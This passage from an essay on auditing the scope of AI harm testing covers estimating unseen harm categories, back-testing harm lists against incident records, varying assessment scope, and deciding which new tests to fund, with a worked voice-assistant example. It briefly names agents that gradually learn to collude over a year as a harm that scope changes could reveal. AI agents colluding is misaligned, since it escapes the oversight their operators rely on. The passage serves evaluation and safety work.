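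An analyst can also estimate how much they haven't seen yet. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the Good–Turing method, which uses the number of types that appear only once. If an analyst sorts 1,000 complaints and finds 30 types with a single complaint each, the chance that the next complaint is of a new type is roughly 30 / 1,000, or 3%.

This estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the categories. Pal and colleagues used data from motion sensors that people wore during 14 activities. When they split the activities by sensor angle and intensity of movement, they got 78 types, and the estimated share of situations with too little data rose. An AI company could make its blind spot look smaller by using broader categories, so it should fix the level of detail before it counts. It must also count before any privacy filter removes the small groups,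 because those include all the types that appear only once.

### Back-testing an old list

A back-test measures how well an earlier list of harms anticipated later incidents. The auditor takes the list in force on a past date, collects later incidents involving the company's products or similar ones, and has two people separately match each incident to the list. This shows what share of the incidents the list covered, which kinds of harm it missed, and how long the company took to add them.

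Allmendinger and colleagues provide a model for this, though they studied companies' risk disclosures to investors, not the companies' tests. They compared each incident with the filing in force when it happened and recorded the exact words that supported each label. This makes it harder to stretch a vague old sentence to fit a new event. An auditor should also write the matching rules before reading the incidents, since almost anything can fit "misuse" in hindsight.

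Incidents are not hard to find. By March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). That is about four reports per incident, so counting reports would give famous cases too much weight. Most reports also lack detailed labels, which the auditor would have to add.

Researchers have built lists of harms from incident records. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) cites one study that derived categories of privacy risk from 321 incidents and another that derived categories of system failure from 283. These categories came from events rather than a team's imagination, although journalists and database editors had already chosen which events to record.

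*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* identifies several questions that an auditor must settle before counting incidents, including whether a near miss counts and whether the same fault in ten hospitals is one incident or ten. Jackson and colleagues add that sources differ widely on how much damage an event caused, and that records often don't show what the AI contributed. Even if the list covered every recorded incident, that would be weak evidence that it covers rare disasters, which may not have happened yet.

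### Changing the unit, the time span or the people affected

The sixth procedure needs only a whiteboard and a few hours. The team writes its current scope as one sentence, such as "one model, answering one user, in one conversation, with possible harm to that user". It then changes one element at a time and asks what could go wrong. The unit could become a team of agents or a whole school, and the time span could become six months or five years. The affected person could be the user's child, a colleague or someone who has never used the product.

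Suppose there are four units, three time spans and four groups of people. Examining every combination would take 48 discussions, but changing one element of the current scope at a time takes only eight. The shorter method misses some harms that appear only when two elements change together, such as agents that gradually learn to collude over a year.

Experiments support changing the unit being assessed: Srinivasan and colleagues found failures in teams of agents that they could not have predicted from one agent's results. Reviewing existing tests can also show which changes of scope are likely to expose gaps. None of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected addressed technology-facilitated violence or cultural, socio-economic or civic harm. Asking about the whole household, rather than only the user, may lead a team to consider an abusive partner who reads the user's messages.

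Jackson and colleagues describe a more systematic version by Wisakanto and colleagues. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. They ask what happens if the system is good at something and what happens if it is bad at it. By asking the second question, they could catch the medical chatbot that gives a wrong dose.

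The usual failure is a long list of vague possibilities. "Harm to society over ten years" applies to almost any technology and gives a tester nothing specific to test. The team should keep a candidate harm only if it can describe a particular person, what happens to them and how the AI system contributes.

### When a new category deserves a test

An audit may produce more candidates than anyone can study. A reasonable rule is to test a new category if the test would probably prevent more harm per day of work than the weakest test already in the programme. The expected benefit is

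*p* × *d* × *h*,

where *p* is the chance that the harm is real at the scale someone suspects, *d* is the chance that the test would reveal it, and *h* is the harm that the company could then prevent. Dividing the result by the cost gives a figure for comparison.

Suppose a chatbot may be reassuring people who need urgent medical care. The team thinks there is a 20% chance that this will seriously harm 50 users a year, all of whom a fix would protect. A five-day test has an 80% chance of detecting the problem, so it would protect an expected 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 8 people, or 1.6 per day of work. If the programme's weakest test takes ten days and protects an expected two people, or 0.2 per day, the new test should replace some of that work. This would hold even if the chance of harm were only 5%, because the new test would still protect an expected 0.4 people per day.

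These numbers are guesses, and the people who would have to fix the problem have a reason to guess low. Someone else should supply *p*, and the team should write down the range within which its decision would stay the same. If the decision depends on a figure that nobody knows, looking at some real conversations for half a day may be more useful than a long argument.

For rare harms, *d* can be tiny. If a harm occurs in a fraction *r* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3 / *n*. A thousand conversations without the harm are therefore good evidence that its rate is below 0.3%, but equally good evidence that the rate is below one in a million would require about three million conversations.

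Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out this boundary in more detail and compares eight sets of tests with it. The tests were adequate for frequent harms but fell short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur also shows that a test is more informative the more differently a safe and an unsafe model would perform on it. Even an impressive attack gives no evidence about whether a model is safe if it would succeed equally often on both.

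A low *d* is therefore a reason to look for a different test, not to ignore the harm. To assess pandemic risk, for example, testers check whether a model can help with the difficult steps of causing a pandemic, rather than searching a random sample of chats for signs that it has caused one. If no informative test exists yet, the programme records the category in the register as unmeasured and sets a date to look again.

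### Objections to auditing scope

Auditing takes time away from improving tests. The company can limit that time by giving the audit a fixed share of the evaluation budget, perhaps a tenth, and stopping when new rounds no longer produce useful categories. Software testers have tried a formal rule, described in *Crowdtesting* (2018), of stopping when the estimated total number of bugs equals the number found. But when two rounds share no bugs, the paper's version takes their sum as the estimated total. Applied on its own, the rule could therefore end the search just when the lack of overlap suggests that many bugs remain. An auditor of harm categories should continue if two rounds have no categories in common.

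The second objection is that audits produce false alarms. Most candidates may well turn out not to be serious, so giving each one a full test would be wasteful. Suppose an audit produces 20 candidates, only two of which are serious, and a full test takes five days. Testing them all would take 100 days. Suppose instead that the company first gives each candidate a half-day check, which sends 90% of the serious candidates on to a full test and clears 80% of the rest. The checks would take ten days and leave about five candidates for full tests, which would bring the total to about 37 days. Each serious candidate would have a 10% chance of being wrongly dismissed. The company should record what happens to each candidate so that it can learn its false-alarm rate.

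A scope audit can also become a formality, with staff filling in the same register each year and changing only the dates. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports similar concerns about red teaming, which sometimes works more as a performance than as a way to reduce risk. Outsiders can check whether any audit has ever led the company to add a test, drop one or delay a release. A company whose list was already good might report no changes once, but a run of such reports would be suspicious in a field that changes this fast. It also helps if outside participants have a right to a written answer to each harm they propose.

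The hardest objection is that auditors have blind spots too. A second auditor hired to check the first will also have them, and the problem is worse if both studied the same subject. Mills's idea of planting defects offers a partial check. Before the audit, someone removes eight known harms from the material that the auditors will see. If the auditors rediscover six of the eight and also find nine new harms, this suggests that they catch about three-quarters of the harms that exist. The total number of new harms would then be about 12, with about three still to be found.

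Briand and colleagues cite a warning that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The same is probably true of harms, because the organiser can only hide harms that somebody has already thought of. Finding all eight would therefore be weak evidence of a good audit, but finding only two would be a clear sign of a poor one. Back-testing is a useful second check because later incidents don't depend on what the auditors can imagine.

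### A worked example

A hypothetical company sells a voice assistant for older people who live alone. The assistant reminds them to take their medicine, orders shopping and chats with them. The company spends 100 staff-days a year testing for six harms: wrong reminders, offensive language, leaks of personal data, scams by outsiders, mistaken purchases and failure to call for help. The tests are short exchanges with one imagined user.

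An auditor from outside the testing team gets 12 staff-days. The auditor uses six of them to have two teams of three people work on separate lists for a day. The first team is three engineers, and the second is a nurse, a social worker and a consumer adviser.

| | Engineers | Care and consumer team | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical harms | 8 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Harms in daily life | 4 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
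| All harms | 12 | 12 | 5 | 29 if pooled, 24 if estimated separately |

The teams have found 19 categories. The pooled estimate suggests that they missed about ten, and the separate estimates suggest five. The auditor trusts neither number much, because the overlaps are only two and three categories, but concludes that the search should continue. Neither team thought of mistaken purchases, which the company already tests for, so the lists are definitely incomplete.

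The auditor spends two days sorting 40,000 conversations from users who agreed to this. In one group of 900 conversations, people describe a symptom and ask whether to see a doctor. The nurse had listed false reassurance as a possible harm, and the auditor now knows that it could occur in about 2% of the conversations.

The back-test takes another two days. The auditor compares the company's list from two years ago with 40 serious complaints received since then. The list covers 26 of them, or 65%. Nine of the other 14 complaints concern relatives who used the shared family account to read conversations or cancel appointments.

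In the last two days, the auditor merges the results and leads a discussion in which the team tries different scopes. When they assess the assistant together with a pharmacy's ordering agent, someone notices that each might rely on the other to check the dose. When they set the time span to a year, the social worker asks whether users will phone their friends less. When they take paid carers as the affected group, the team wonders whether councils will cut home visits.

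The company applies its rule and makes six decisions.

| Candidate harm | Decision | Reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| False reassurance about symptoms | Test before the next release | A nurse can judge scripted conversations; five days |
| Control by a relative | Test before the next release | Testers try to misuse a family account; two days |
| Doses that neither agent checks | Exclude for now | The pharmacy link doesn't exist yet; reopen before it launches |
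| Less contact with friends | Start a six-month study | Short tests can't detect it; interview users at the start and end |
| Worse service for people with regional accents | Close after a half-day check | The check found no difference; reopen if complaints appear |
| Fewer visits from carers | Exclude for now | The company has no data on visits; ask councils and review in a year |

The two immediate tests need seven days. The company frees those days by cutting its annual retest for offensive language from ten days to three, because the retest has found almost nothing for three years. It funds the six-month study separately, because the study would otherwise use most of the testing budget.

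All six decisions go into the public register. A few weeks later, a council that buys the assistant tells the company that it is already planning to reduce home visits, so the company reopens that entry eleven months early.
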